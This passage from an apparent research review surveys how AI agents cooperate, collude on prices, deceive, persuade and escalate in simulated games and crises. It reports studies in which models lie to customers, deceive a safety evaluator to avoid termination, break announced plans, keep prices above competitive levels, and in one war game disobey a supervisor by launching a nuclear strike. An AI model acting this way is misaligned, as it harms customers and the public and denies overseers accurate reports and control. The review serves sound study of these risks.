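| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | under 3% |

Gemini 3 Pro still cooperated more than half the time in the ninth round and then stopped completely. Affonso suggests that Gemini cooperates to build trust and then exploits that trust, while Claude may value cooperation for its own sake. But he acknowledges that Claude may just not have reasoned backwards from the last round. Either way, someone who relies on a partner's good record needs to know whether the next deal is the last one, because the partner may stop cooperating then.

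Cooperation rates also changed between versions from the same developer. Among OpenAI's small models, the rate fell from 50.3 percent for GPT-4o mini to 1.5 percent for GPT-5 Nano. But the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4 percent of the time, so OpenAI's models did not all become less cooperative. Google's Flash models rose from 8.3 percent to 56.8 percent between versions 2.0 and 3. A company that updates its purchasing agent could therefore find that it negotiates very differently.

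Comparing large models with small ones is risky in this dataset. The large models played only against fixed strategies, with one trial for each combination of game and opponent, while most of the small ones also played against each other. A model like Claude Opus 4.6, which mostly copies its partner's last move, will have a high average cooperation rate against cooperative partners and a low one against defectors.

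The instructions may also affect whether models cooperate. In *CoopEval* (2026), Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues told six models to maximise their own points in four dilemmas. When the models played only once, all except the older GPT-4o consistently defected, including models that do not write out their reasoning before answering. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) had found that models trained to reason often took advantage of others' contributions to a common fund, whereas traditional models cooperated about as well as people do.

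Models cooperated much more when games were repeated. Tewolde and colleagues rescaled the payoffs so that 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The average payoff was 0.07 in single games and 0.59 when the same players had an 80 percent chance of another round after each one. It rose to 0.99 in a simulated population whose users switch to the models with the highest payoffs. The same kind of selection had eliminated cooperation in the tournament with the 75 percent chance of ending. This difference fits the theory that selection favours cooperation only when cooperating leads to higher payoffs.

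Repetition helped much less when partners changed. When the models met a random partner each round and could see that partner's recent choices, the average was only 0.32. It fell to 0.23 when they could also see how the partner's earlier partners had behaved. The models cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated with someone else than with one that had no record. This is a bad sign for open marketplaces, where an agent may rarely meet the same partner twice and has to rely on reputation.

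### Cooperation over many generations

Strategies can also change during an experiment as agents pass them on. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024), Vallinder and Hughes gave each agent 10 units of a resource and paired the agents at random. One agent in each pair could give some of its units to the other, which received twice that amount. If everyone gives generously, everyone gains, but each agent keeps all its own units by giving nothing. The best-performing half of the agents survived each generation, and new agents wrote their strategies after seeing advice from the survivors.

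Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* that, over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, fell among those based on GPT-4o and did not reliably rise among those based on Gemini 1.5. All three populations faced the same incentives, so a group's starting habits may determine whether it becomes more or less cooperative.

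But selection may not be the cause, because models may drift in one direction whenever they write new versions of a strategy, as Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge. Pilgrim and colleagues tested for such drift in a separate experiment, in which a model rewrote the instructions of agents that solve arithmetic problems. Even when the surviving agents were chosen at random, accuracy rose from 38 to 67 percent over 25 rounds. The experiment had only ten runs, so the rise could still be chance, but drift of that size could easily be mistaken for the effect of selection.

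### Sharing a lake

A shared resource creates a similar dilemma with more players. In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024) built a simulation called GovSim in which five agents fish a lake for 12 months. The fish left in the lake double each month, up to a limit of 100 tons. If each agent catches 10 tons a month from a full lake, the remaining 50 tons grow back to 100.

Suppose one agent catches 12 tons instead. The lake then recovers only to 96 tons, so the group has to limit its next catch to 46 tons to bring it back to 100. If all five share this cut equally, each catches 9.2 tons in the second month. Over the two months, the greedy agent gets 21.2 tons instead of 20, each of the others gets 19.2, and the group loses 2 tons in total. If all five try to catch 12 tons each month, the lake is empty after three months and they have caught 160 tons, compared with 600 over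 the year at 10 tons each.

In a 2024 game in which AI agents shared a resource, most models used it up within one or two simulated months. GPT-4o did best, making the resource last the full year in 53.3 percent of runs across several versions of the game, including ones about a pasture and a polluted river. That share fell to 33.3 percent when a selfish newcomer joined the group. Letting the agents talk to each other reduced overuse by 21 percent.

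These models are now several generations old, and newer ones seem to do better. Rehm (2026) tested eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in an altered version of the fishing game in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* When fish were plentiful, the lake and at least one agent lasted all 12 rounds in 72.5 percent of runs, compared with an average of about 13 percent for the 13 models in the main 2024 comparison. However, Rehm's agents had to catch 7 units per round to stay in the game, and the lake could supply 10 units each, which may have made it easier for them to settle on a safe amount.

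Rehm also let agents write laws as short computer programs and vote on them. The share of runs that finished without any agent starving rose from 52.5 to 75 percent. This increase was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, so it could be due to chance.

Agents that cannot talk find it harder to coordinate, especially if they are copies of the same model. Suppose two copies have to pick different targets out of eight. If both choose at random with the same odds, they succeed at most seven times in eight, and if both reason to the same obvious target, they always fail. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) told each agent to work out a division of labour from the situation and its assigned role, instead of predicting what the others would do. In GovSim without communication, this raised the total gain from 207 to 400. Failure in such tests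 can therefore come from poor coordination as well as from greed, and changing the instructions may be enough to fix the coordination.

### Cooperation by expulsion

In Rehm's hardest version, the lake shrinks until it yields only 28 units per round, which is enough for four agents. Five agents need 35, so they can all survive only if they have savings. The agents often proposed laws to expel a member, but when a preview of the law showed who would be expelled, they passed it only 1.6 percent of the time. Only 2.5 percent of the groups got through without starvation.

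Two changes each raised this to 27.5 percent, or 11 of 40 runs. The first let the agents reason at greater length, and all 11 successful groups expelled at least one member. The second gave the agents a common reserve of 100 units, and ten of the 11 successful groups kept all five members. Rehm's main measure gives both versions the same score because it does not count an expelled agent as having starved, even though the two outcomes are very different for that agent.

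### How pricing programs learn not to compete

Competing sellers also face a Prisoner's Dilemma, but their customers are better off when the sellers "defect" by cutting prices. Suppose two petrol stations each earn $500 a day if both charge a high price and $200 if both charge a low one. If only one cuts its price, it earns $800 and the other earns $100. On any single day, each station earns more by charging the low price, whatever the other does.

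Now suppose each station answers a price cut with two days of low prices before returning to the high price. A station that cuts its price earns 800 + 200 + 200 = $1,200 over three days, but it would have earned $1,500 by keeping the price high. Both stations therefore earn more by not competing.

Programs can learn this without anyone instructing them to collude. Affonso cites a well-known demonstration from 2020 by Calvano and co-authors, whose programs used a trial-and-error method called Q-learning. Such a program keeps an estimate of how much profit each price will bring in the long run, given the prices both sellers charged last time. With the two petrol stations, the learning could go as follows:

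1. Both programs try out prices at random. After each day, a program adjusts its estimate for the price it chose, based on that day's profit and on how good the new situation looks.
2. Cutting the price brings in $800 at once, so at first it looks attractive.
3. The other program finds that after a cut by its rival, it earns $100 by keeping its price high and $200 by lowering it. It learns to answer a cut with a cut.
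4. A cut now leads to several days of low profits. These feed back into the first program's estimates, and cutting starts to look worse.
5. Random experiments eventually bring both programs back to the high price at the same time. They learn that staying there is worth more than a quick gain, and keep to it as they experiment less.

How long the punishment must last to deter a price cut depends on how much the program values later profits. Suppose each day's profit counts 90 percent as much as the previous day's. Keeping the high price forever, at $500 a day, is then worth 500 / 0.1 = $5,000. A single cut earns $800 that day. If two days of low prices at $200 a day follow before the high price returns, the total is worth 800 + 180 + 162 + 3,645 = $4,787, so the cut doesn't pay. With only one day of punishment, the total would be $5,030, and the cut would pay slightly.

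To check that their programs had learned to punish price cuts, Calvano and co-authors forced one program to cut its price. The other responded by cutting its own, and both then gradually returned to high prices. The programs could communicate only through their prices.

Language models do not need this kind of training, because their general training already covers a good deal about business. In a 2024 paper, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had models set prices for competing sellers. The models quickly reached prices above the competitive level, partly to avoid a price war, and small changes to the wording of their instructions substantially affected the prices. Pilgrim and colleagues mention a 2026 study by Tian in which two sellers coordinated their prices using strategic advice written by a separate language model. Agents also coordinated prices in 2026 in Vending-Bench Arena, a test by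 the company Andon Labs in which language models run competing vending businesses.

### Do these results apply to real markets?

Sceptics can point out that Calvano's programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice in a simulated market that hardly changed. A real seller would lose money while experimenting for that long, and in the meantime costs would change and new competitors would arrive. The programs also learned alongside others of the same kind, whereas a real competitor may use different software or none at all.

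High prices are also harder to sustain with more competitors. Suppose several equal sellers share a total profit of $1,000 a day. If one slightly undercuts the others, it takes the whole $1,000 for a day, and then competition reduces everyone's profit to zero. With two sellers, each keeps its price high only if tomorrow's profit counts at least half as much as today's. With ten sellers, each earns only $100 a day at the high price, so tomorrow's profit has to count at least 90 percent as much as today's.

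But the same calculation shows why software might make collusion easier. If programs check each other's prices every few minutes, a seller that cuts its price earns extra profit for minutes instead of days. Profits a few minutes from now are worth almost exactly as much as profits now, so in principle even ten sellers could keep prices high. Companies can also train programs in simulation before using them, and language models largely remove the need for practice.

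The best evidence from a real market comes from German petrol stations whose margins rose after they adopted pricing software, especially in markets with just two stations. This rise is hard to dismiss as a laboratory artifact, although nobody has shown that the programs punished price cuts. The risk therefore seems greatest where a few sellers can see each other's prices and respond quickly. The simulations are a poor guide to how much prices would rise in any particular market.

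A company might also end up with agents that avoid competing even if it never trained them to. In Pilgrim and colleagues' experiment, all the agents used the same model and differed only in their written instructions. Nobody told them how they were paid, and they had no memory of earlier rounds. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using an altered copy of a successful agent's instructions. In one version, the agents paid for every piece of text they produced but lost nothing by giving wrong answers. Accuracy fell from 37 to 10 percent, because agents that wrote less survived longer but made more mistakes.

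Selection could work similarly in pricing, which the experiment did not involve. If a company keeps whichever pricing agents earn the most, it may end up with agents that never start a price war, even if nothing in their instructions mentions competitors.

### Collusion without an agreement

This creates a problem for competition law. In the United States and the European Union, the rules against cartels mainly target agreements and other forms of coordination between companies. Two station owners who meet and fix a price break the law, but they usually don't if each watches the other's sign and independently decides not to undercut it, even though drivers pay the same high price.

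The owners of two pricing programs may never have spoken to each other, and each may have told its program only to maximise profit. It is also unclear what it would mean for the programs to intend anything. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) use "colluding" to describe a pattern of behaviour and its effects, without implying that AI agents have intentions. This usage is sensible for research, but a court that has to find an agreement may need more than the behaviour and its effects.

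A law could instead prohibit the effect, whatever caused it. But prices can also be high because costs have risen, and two stations may raise them on the same day because both pay more for fuel. Prices alone may not be enough for investigators to tell these cases apart. They could learn more by running copies of the programs, forcing one to cut its price and seeing how the other responds, as Calvano and co-authors did. This would require access to both companies' software, and language models might behave differently if they recognised the test.

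Language models may leave more evidence of coordination than older pricing programs, because investigators can read any messages in which agents propose common prices to each other. This helps only if companies keep the messages and the agents coordinate in words. Reid and colleagues warn that some failures arise from interactions between agents that no single organisation's controls can address. An owner who carefully inspects one station's program may find nothing wrong, because the high price depends on how the other station's program responds.

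### Who bears the cost?

An AI system that cooperates well in the Prisoner's Dilemma might also help sustain a cartel. Claude Opus 4.6 usually cooperated after its partner cooperated and rarely did so after a defection. Two petrol stations that behaved this way, each keeping its price high unless the other cut its own, could keep prices high for a long time. GPT-5 Nano almost always defected, which here would mean undercutting the other station, to the benefit of drivers. Affonso did not test whether the models behave the same way when they set prices, so this example extrapolates from their choices in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

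Agents can also cooperate against the wishes of the people responsible for them. According to METR's August 2026 investigation of the attack on Hugging Face, hundreds of OpenAI's agents that were supposed to be isolated from each other shared messages and joined in a single effort. This would count as successful teamwork if judged only by how well the agents worked together.

Hammond and colleagues recommend testing AI systems both for their ability to cooperate and for dangerous abilities such as collusion, but the same behaviour can count as cooperation or collusion. The scale that Tewolde and colleagues use counts only the players' payoffs, so two stations that always charged the high price would score a perfect 1. Their joint profit is $1,000 a day instead of $400, and the extra $600 comes from drivers who are not part of the game. A test of cooperation therefore has to include the payoffs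 of everyone the agents affect, or it will give a cartel the same high score as agents that manage a lake well.

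## How do AI systems deceive and manipulate those they deal with?

Pricing programs influence each other only through prices, but agents that use language can also mislead others with what they say. Suppose the assistant is trying to sell the bicycle for $90, although the owner would accept $60. It could lie by inventing a rival buyer who has offered $85, or bluff by saying it will refuse anything below $90. It could disclose selectively, praising the new tyres without mentioning the worn brakes. Or it could message the buyer all night until he is too tired to think clearly.

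A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false. A bluff misrepresents the speaker's own strength or intentions, with or without words, since a confident opening offer can be enough. Selective disclosure uses only true statements. Each of these is deception if it causes a false belief and is used because that false belief is useful. Manipulation changes a person's choice by bypassing or exploiting their reasoning, and it doesn't require a false belief.

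Researchers have tested AI systems mostly for falsehoods. In *From Hallucination to Scheming*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 50 tests of misleading output from language models. All 50 covered made-up claims, but only nine covered omissions, and only three touched on true statements that mislead, which a fact-checker looking only for errors would miss.

### When does talk inform?

Game theorists call a message cheap talk if sending it does not itself change the sender's payoff and does not bind anyone. In 1982, the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel worked out how much such messages can reveal when the sender's and receiver's interests partly conflict.

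Suppose a mechanic inspects a bicycle and tells the owner how much work it needs. The amount needed is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100 minutes. The owner wants to pay for exactly that much work, but the mechanic would like to do 10 minutes more. If the owner believed exact figures, the mechanic would add 10 minutes. The owner would learn to subtract 10, the mechanic would then add 20, and so on, so the owner cannot trust exact figures.

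But the owner can still believe the mechanic if the mechanic says only "small job" or "big job". Suppose a small job means less than 30 minutes. The owner then orders the average time for that kind of job, which is 15 minutes for a small one and 65 for a big one. If the bicycle needs exactly 30 minutes, the mechanic would like 40, which is halfway between 15 and 65, so he doesn't mind which he says. If it needs less, he prefers the order for 15 minutes, and if it needs more, he prefers 65, so he has no reason to lie.

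If the mechanic wants b extra minutes, the line between small and big jobs is at 50 − 2b. It reaches zero when b is 25, and for any b that large or larger, nothing he says can inform the owner. Talk is also useless if the owner never listens, because the mechanic then has no reason to choose his words carefully, so the owner is right to ignore them.

### Steering people with true statements

A sender can sometimes do better by committing in advance to what it will reveal. Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow analysed this in 2011 under the name Bayesian persuasion.

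Suppose a dealer has 100 used bicycles, 30 sound and 70 faulty, and buyers can't tell them apart. A buyer gains $50 from a sound bicycle and loses $50 on a faulty one, so he buys only if the chance that it is sound is at least 50 percent. Without more information, the chance is 30 percent, and the dealer sells nothing. If a thorough inspection shows buyers which bicycles are sound, the dealer sells those 30.

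Suppose the dealer instead chooses a less thorough inspection, which all 30 sound bicycles and 30 of the faulty ones pass. Half of these 60 bicycles are sound, which is just enough for buyers to accept them, so the dealer sells all 60. The buyers know how the inspection works, and every certificate is true. But the buyers' total gain is 30 × $50 − 30 × $50 = $0, compared with $1,500 after a thorough inspection.

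This works only if the dealer can't change the inspection after seeing the bicycles. Otherwise he would pass all 100, and the certificate would mean nothing. An AI system could commit to an inspection by letting buyers read the program that carries it out. So the transparency that makes promises credible can also help a sender steer its audience. The dealer steers these buyers without deceiving them, but he would deceive a buyer who didn't know about the gaps in the inspection.

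### Did CICERO deceive?

The best-known early dispute about deception by an AI agent concerns CICERO, which Meta presented in 2022. It played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private and then all move at once, with nothing binding them to their promises. In 40 online games against people, CICERO ranked in the top 10 percent of participants who had played more than one game.

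CICERO planned its moves and wrote messages to match the plan. Meta's researchers trained it partly on dialogue they had selected for truthfulness, and described it as largely honest. Peter Park and co-authors disputed that description in 2024. In one of their examples, CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to move into the North Sea, then told England it would defend England if anyone moved there.

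One defence is that CICERO's messages matched its plans when it sent them, and that it broke promises only because those plans later changed. This could explain many betrayals, but it doesn't easily explain one in which CICERO arranged the attack before reassuring the victim. Shi et al. count CICERO's betrayals as deception chosen to advance an objective. However, a few striking transcripts don't show how often it did this, and Diplomacy players expect some betrayal.

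### Language models against each other

Language models can now play such games without special training. *Scheming Ability in LLM-to-LLM Strategic Interactions* (Pham, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, which newer models have since overtaken. In one game, one model plays Maya, a restaurant adviser, and another plays a tourist who wants authentic Hawaiian food. Maya can recommend a restaurant that serves it or an overpriced one that pays her a 20 percent commission.

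Some instructions told Maya to lie if necessary to earn the commission, while others told her only to balance her business needs against her reputation. Even with the milder instructions, three of the four models mostly recommended the overpriced restaurant when the tourist fully trusted Maya and both could see past consultations. Claude did so in 85 percent of trials. In another game, a model undergoing a safety evaluation could either confess that it was misaligned or deceive the evaluator. All four models always chose to deceive, even when they weren't told to.

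However, the milder instructions were far from neutral. They included critics' accusations that Maya recommended only her sponsors. In the safety evaluation, they described the model as infected by insecure code, now misaligned, and at risk of being terminated by the evaluator. A model that simply played the part as written would deceive, so the results are better evidence of these models' ability to deceive than of their tendency to do so.

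### Who lies without being told to?

To measure a model's own tendency to lie, researchers have to make sure that it knows the truth and hasn't been told to lie. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) introduces a test called KnownLieBench, in which 18 models work as customer service agents. Each model first answers a neutral question, such as whether a customer is entitled to a refund to their card, and only the cases it answers correctly count. The model then deals with the customer, played by another language model, under one of two sets of instructions. One gives it a business reason to keep the money but never mentions lying, while the other tells it to deny the entitlement and invent an explanation.

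| Model (customers with low initial trust) | Lied with only an incentive | Lied when instructed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.4% | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 53.1% | 85.9% |

Across all 18 models, the average lying rate was about 25 percent with only an incentive to lie and 69 percent with instructions to lie. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lie at almost the same rate when instructed to, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro is much more likely to lie with only an incentive, a difference that a test using only instructions would miss.

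Customers' initial trust hardly affected how often models lied, but lies worked more often on trusting customers. Among the 11 models that lied most, lies told without being instructed to succeeded about 18 percent of the time with distrustful customers and 58 percent with trusting ones. This difference is partly due to the design, since the researchers made trusting customers less likely to check.

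*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) used a broader definition of deception to test eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GLM-5.2, which had also taken KnownLieBench. In the test, four agents each choose one of four rooms. Three rooms contain food, and the fourth is a "death room", where an agent loses 1 point. An agent alone with food gets 2 points, two that share get 1 each, and larger groups get nothing. Only one agent knows which room is the death room. Its instructions describe this knowledge as secret and tell it to maximise its score, but don't mention deception.

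If one uninformed agent enters the death room, the other three can each have a food room to themselves, for a total of 5 points. If everyone avoids it, the best possible total is 6, but two agents have to share a room. Honesty is therefore better for the group, but the informed agent risks having to share.

The informed agent acted deceptively in 73 percent of 392 runs, counting silence as deception. The rate ranged from 6 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100 percent for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. Grok usually stayed silent or went along with a plan that put someone else in the death room, while the two Claude models usually proposed the death room to another agent. Only one run was classified as involving false statements about a room's safety or the agent's own knowledge.

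When all the agents knew that one of them had the information, most models became much more honest. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of deception fell from 90 percent to zero. However, the number of runs classified as false statements rose from 1 to 42, and in 39 of these, the informed agent denied knowing anything. Being asked directly seems to push an agent either to tell the truth or to lie instead of staying silent.

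In a separate test, the researchers told the informed agent that the death room was permanently fatal. Only Claude Opus 5's rate changed substantially, falling from 100 to 76 percent. Casey and colleagues acknowledge that a model may take deception less seriously in a game than in real use.

Permission to lie can also increase deception. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), agents in an environmental game misstated their next move 44 percent of the time without permission to lie and 65 percent of the time with it. *Evolving Deception* (2026) reports that permission led agents bidding for contracts to deceive more without winning more often.

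### Did they plan to break their word?

An agent that does something other than what it announced may have changed its mind, as CICERO's defenders argued. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) therefore asked models to write a private plan, make a public announcement, and then act. In the games where models broke their word most often, their private plans had described the deviation in more than 90 percent of cases. But when GPT-5.2 broke its word in a game where one player must volunteer to bear a cost, its plan had described the deviation in only 4.5 percent of cases. The plans are also text that a model produces, so they may not reveal what drives its choices.

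A model could be honest in one game and deceptive in another. Claude Opus 4.6 never broke its word in a game where everyone's reward depended on the lowest effort any player made, but did so 62 percent of the time in the volunteering game. Broken announcements did not always hurt the other players. In a game about splitting a restaurant bill, groups of Llama 4 Maverick agents kept announcing expensive meals and then ordering cheap ones, which left all of them better off than if they had ordered what they announced.

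*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that nine models broke promises in 56.6 percent of scenarios, usually without mentioning this in their reasoning. However, the researchers had chosen the promises, so the models may not have treated them as their own.

Detecting deception may also depend on whether it is spontaneous. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compared the internal patterns linked to spontaneous and instructed deception in a Llama model. Their similarity was about 0.5, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. Detectors trained on instructed deception also transferred less well to spontaneous deception than the other way round. A lie detector trained on instructed lies may therefore miss some of the lies a model tells unprompted.

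### Persuading people

AI systems can also change people's minds, and in text conversations they now do this better than experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with a person or an AI model without being told which, and rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

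| Human persuaders | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation, and could win up to £1,000. As coaching, they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

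The AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. It replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and was no more persuasive than the coached debaters.

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025) had already linked persuasion to the number of claims a model makes. The researchers randomly assigned prompts to conversations, so they could compare prompts that led the model to make more claims with prompts that led it to make fewer. Training models to persuade increased their persuasive effect by up to 51 percent, and prompting increased it by up to 27 percent. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

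Changing someone's mind with good evidence is not manipulation. But in the 2026 experiments, inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. A person who receives 37 claims in about 14 minutes has little chance to check them. A system that persuades people by exploiting this comes close to manipulation, even if nobody designed it to mislead.

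In the fourth experiment, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, and professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased it by 7 pence.

Most of these effects faded. Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 to 1.9 points, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the humans had a detectable effect on a new donation decision after about four and a half months. The participants were also paid to talk to a stranger, whereas many voters would ignore a stranger's message. Friends, doctors or experienced salespeople might do better than the human persuaders in these experiments, especially face to face.

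### Shaping what another agent learns

An agent can steer another that learns from experience through its actions alone, without sending any messages. Suppose A and B repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used so far. A cooperates 60 percent of the time after B has cooperated, and never after B has defected. If B always defects, it gets 1 per round. If B always cooperates, it gets 1.8 on average and A gets 3.8, the same unequal split as in the earlier example of two programs. If B learns by gradually adjusting how often it cooperates, it will therefore end up always cooperating, while A keeps exploiting it by defecting 40 percent of the time.

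This is called opponent shaping. An ordinary learning agent treats the other side's strategy as fixed when it improves its own. In 2018, Jakob Foerster and co-authors introduced LOLA, a method that also accounts for how the agent's changes will affect the other's next learning step. Two LOLA agents learned to cooperate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma by copying each other's moves, whereas ordinary learners mostly ended up defecting. Shaping can lead to fair cooperation, as it did here, or to the lopsided result in the example.

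Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi adapted the idea to language models in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025). Their agents steered other learning agents into exploitable behaviour in competitive games and into better coordination in cooperative ones. The other agents kept learning during these experiments, whereas most deployed language models don't update their weights during a conversation. Deployed models do adapt to what they have read so far, however, so a patient partner may still be able to influence their behaviour over the course of a conversation.

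Language models can also be talked into bad choices, like the agents that sold below their principals' limits in the bargaining experiments. But suspecting everyone is a poor defence. In Four Bridges, 44 percent of agents that openly doubted an honest warning entered the death room, compared with 21 percent of those that didn't. Their doubts were understandable, because nobody had told them that any agent had inside knowledge. In runs with an honest informed agent, someone entered the death room 88 percent of the time when agents lacked this information, but in only 1 of 229 runs when they had it.

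### Does deception show a wrong objective?

An AI system may deceive because it has the wrong objective or because it is faithfully serving its principal. If a company wants to avoid paying refunds, an agent that lies to customers may be doing what the company wants, and aligning it better with the company would not prevent the harm to customers. If the company would have forbidden the lie, perhaps for fear of being sued, the lie is a control failure.

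The survey *AI Deception* (2025) defines deception by its effects. Roughly, a message is deceptive if it gives the receiver a mistaken belief and the receiver then acts on that belief in a way that benefits the sender. This definition lets researchers identify deception without settling whether a model has intentions, but identifying deception this way doesn't reveal its cause. The survey lists possible causes in training, including imitation of human text, rewards that don't match what developers want, and goals that carry over badly to new situations.

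In Four Bridges, each agent had instructions to maximise its score, so deceiving the others served that objective. CICERO is less clear, because Meta wanted it both to win and to be largely honest. An agent that deceives its own principal, particularly about what it is doing or why, would be better evidence of a wrong objective. Such deception is also more dangerous, because the principal can't correct a problem that the agent hides.

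One kind of deception may lead to the other. Casey and colleagues suspect that models acquire deceptive tendencies in training that could appear wherever the incentives are similar. If so, rewarding an agent for misleading customers might also make it more willing to mislead its developer. None of these experiments tested this effect directly.

### What would honesty cost?

Developers could require their agents to be honest with everyone, but they would have to define honesty. A rule against lying would stop the bicycle assistant from inventing a rival buyer, but not from keeping quiet about the brakes. In Four Bridges, such a rule might have changed little, because most of the deception involved silence or harmful suggestions. A duty to reveal everything would be too strict, because if the buyer asked for the seller's lowest price, her assistant would have to say $60, and he would have no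 reason to offer more.

Human professions allow some misleading statements in negotiation and forbid others. The American Bar Association's model rules forbid lawyers to make false statements of material fact to outsiders, but a comment on the rules ordinarily exempts statements about what settlement a client would accept. An AI agent could follow a stricter rule that lets it withhold the worst deal it would accept but not misstate it. Even this rule has a drawback, because if sellers with high minimum prices readily reveal them, a seller's silence suggests that its minimum is low.

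In the earlier dispute over 100 units, A would lose by always revealing its strength truthfully. B offered 60 to be safe when A had a 50 percent chance of being strong, but it would offer only 30 if it knew A was ordinary. A's average would therefore fall from 60 to 45, and B's would rise from 40 to 55.

If the chance is 30 percent, honesty saves 12 units on average by preventing the fights that B's low offer would otherwise cause. But A still averages 39, and B gets the whole benefit. So A's principal has no reason to pay for an honest agent in either case. A company that is sometimes in A's position and sometimes in B's would still gain from a rule that binds everyone, because it prevents fights no matter who benefits from a particular deal.

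Four Bridges also provides some experimental evidence that honesty can put a model at a disadvantage. Casey and colleagues used two methods to make an open-weight model, Qwen3.6-27B, more honest. The first adjusts the model's internal computations while it runs, and the second trains it further. Deception fell from 86 percent of runs to 0 percent with the first method and 6 percent with the second. But the model also had a food room to itself less often, in 27 and 37 percent of runs respectively, down from 80 percent. Its partners were quick to act on its warnings and could reach a room before it did, so a faster model might have lost less.

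Honesty may be less of a disadvantage when the parties will meet again, because a principal whose agent has a record of telling the truth can settle disputes that others would have to fight over. This depends on partners being able to check what the agent said. For example, a buyer will notice worn brakes within a week, but may never find out that the seller would have accepted a lower price.

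## Do AI systems make threats and escalate in simulated crises?

Governments that misjudge each other's threats can end up at war. Researchers study how language models handle such threats by having them act as national leaders, or as advisers to leaders, in simulated crises.

### What a crisis simulation measures

Researchers assign the model a country, describe a dispute and list the moves it can make. They score each move by how far it escalates the conflict. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used a ladder of 30 moves based on one that the strategist Herman Kahn published in 1965. The models saw descriptions of the moves but not the scores.

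| Score | Move |
|---|---|
| −95 | Surrender completely |
| 0 | Return all forces to their positions before the crisis |
| 30 | Impose comprehensive sanctions |
| 70 | Advance on the ground under sustained bombardment |
| 125 | Announce that nuclear weapons are "under consideration" |
| 350 | Target the opponent's forces and demand withdrawal |
| 450 | Carry out a tactical nuclear strike on a military target |
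| 850 | Target major cities and demand surrender |
| 1000 | Attack the capital and population centres with nuclear weapons |

Each turn, both models assess the situation, predict the other's move, announce an intention and choose an action, which may differ from the announcement. They act simultaneously. The side with the higher score gains territory in proportion to the gap, and a large enough lead wins the game. Moves at 125 or above carry a 5 to 15 percent risk of an accident that raises the action by up to three rungs, and only the side that has the accident knows it was one.

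The prompts also set the stakes and, in some scenarios, a deadline. In one scenario, two countries compete for mineral deposits, and whoever holds more territory after 15 turns gets everything. In another, intelligence reports warn of an imminent nuclear attack, and the prompt includes the words "success requires decisive nuclear action". None of the seven scenarios mentions any benefit from compromising.

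This makes the game different from the dispute over 100 units, where a fight wastes 40 units and both sides prefer a deal. In Payne's game, one side's territorial gain is always the other's loss. War wears down both armies, but territory decides the winner, so a side that makes a concession only moves closer to defeat.

### The first war games

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), by Juan-Pablo Rivera and co-authors, describes an early experiment that put models in charge of eight simulated nations. All five models tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, escalated at first. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), peaceful moves were more common than escalating ones, but most models occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. A 2025 study by Xu and co-authors found similar behaviour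 in 12 later models, and in some runs a model disobeyed its supervisor by launching a nuclear strike.

*Human vs. Machine* (2024), by Max Lamparth and co-authors, compared models with human experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, with no nuclear options. The two groups agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. The models' aggressiveness depended partly on whether the researchers had them simulate a discussion among the players or simply state a team's actions. The models also failed to reflect differences in the players' backgrounds.

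### Payne's nuclear crises

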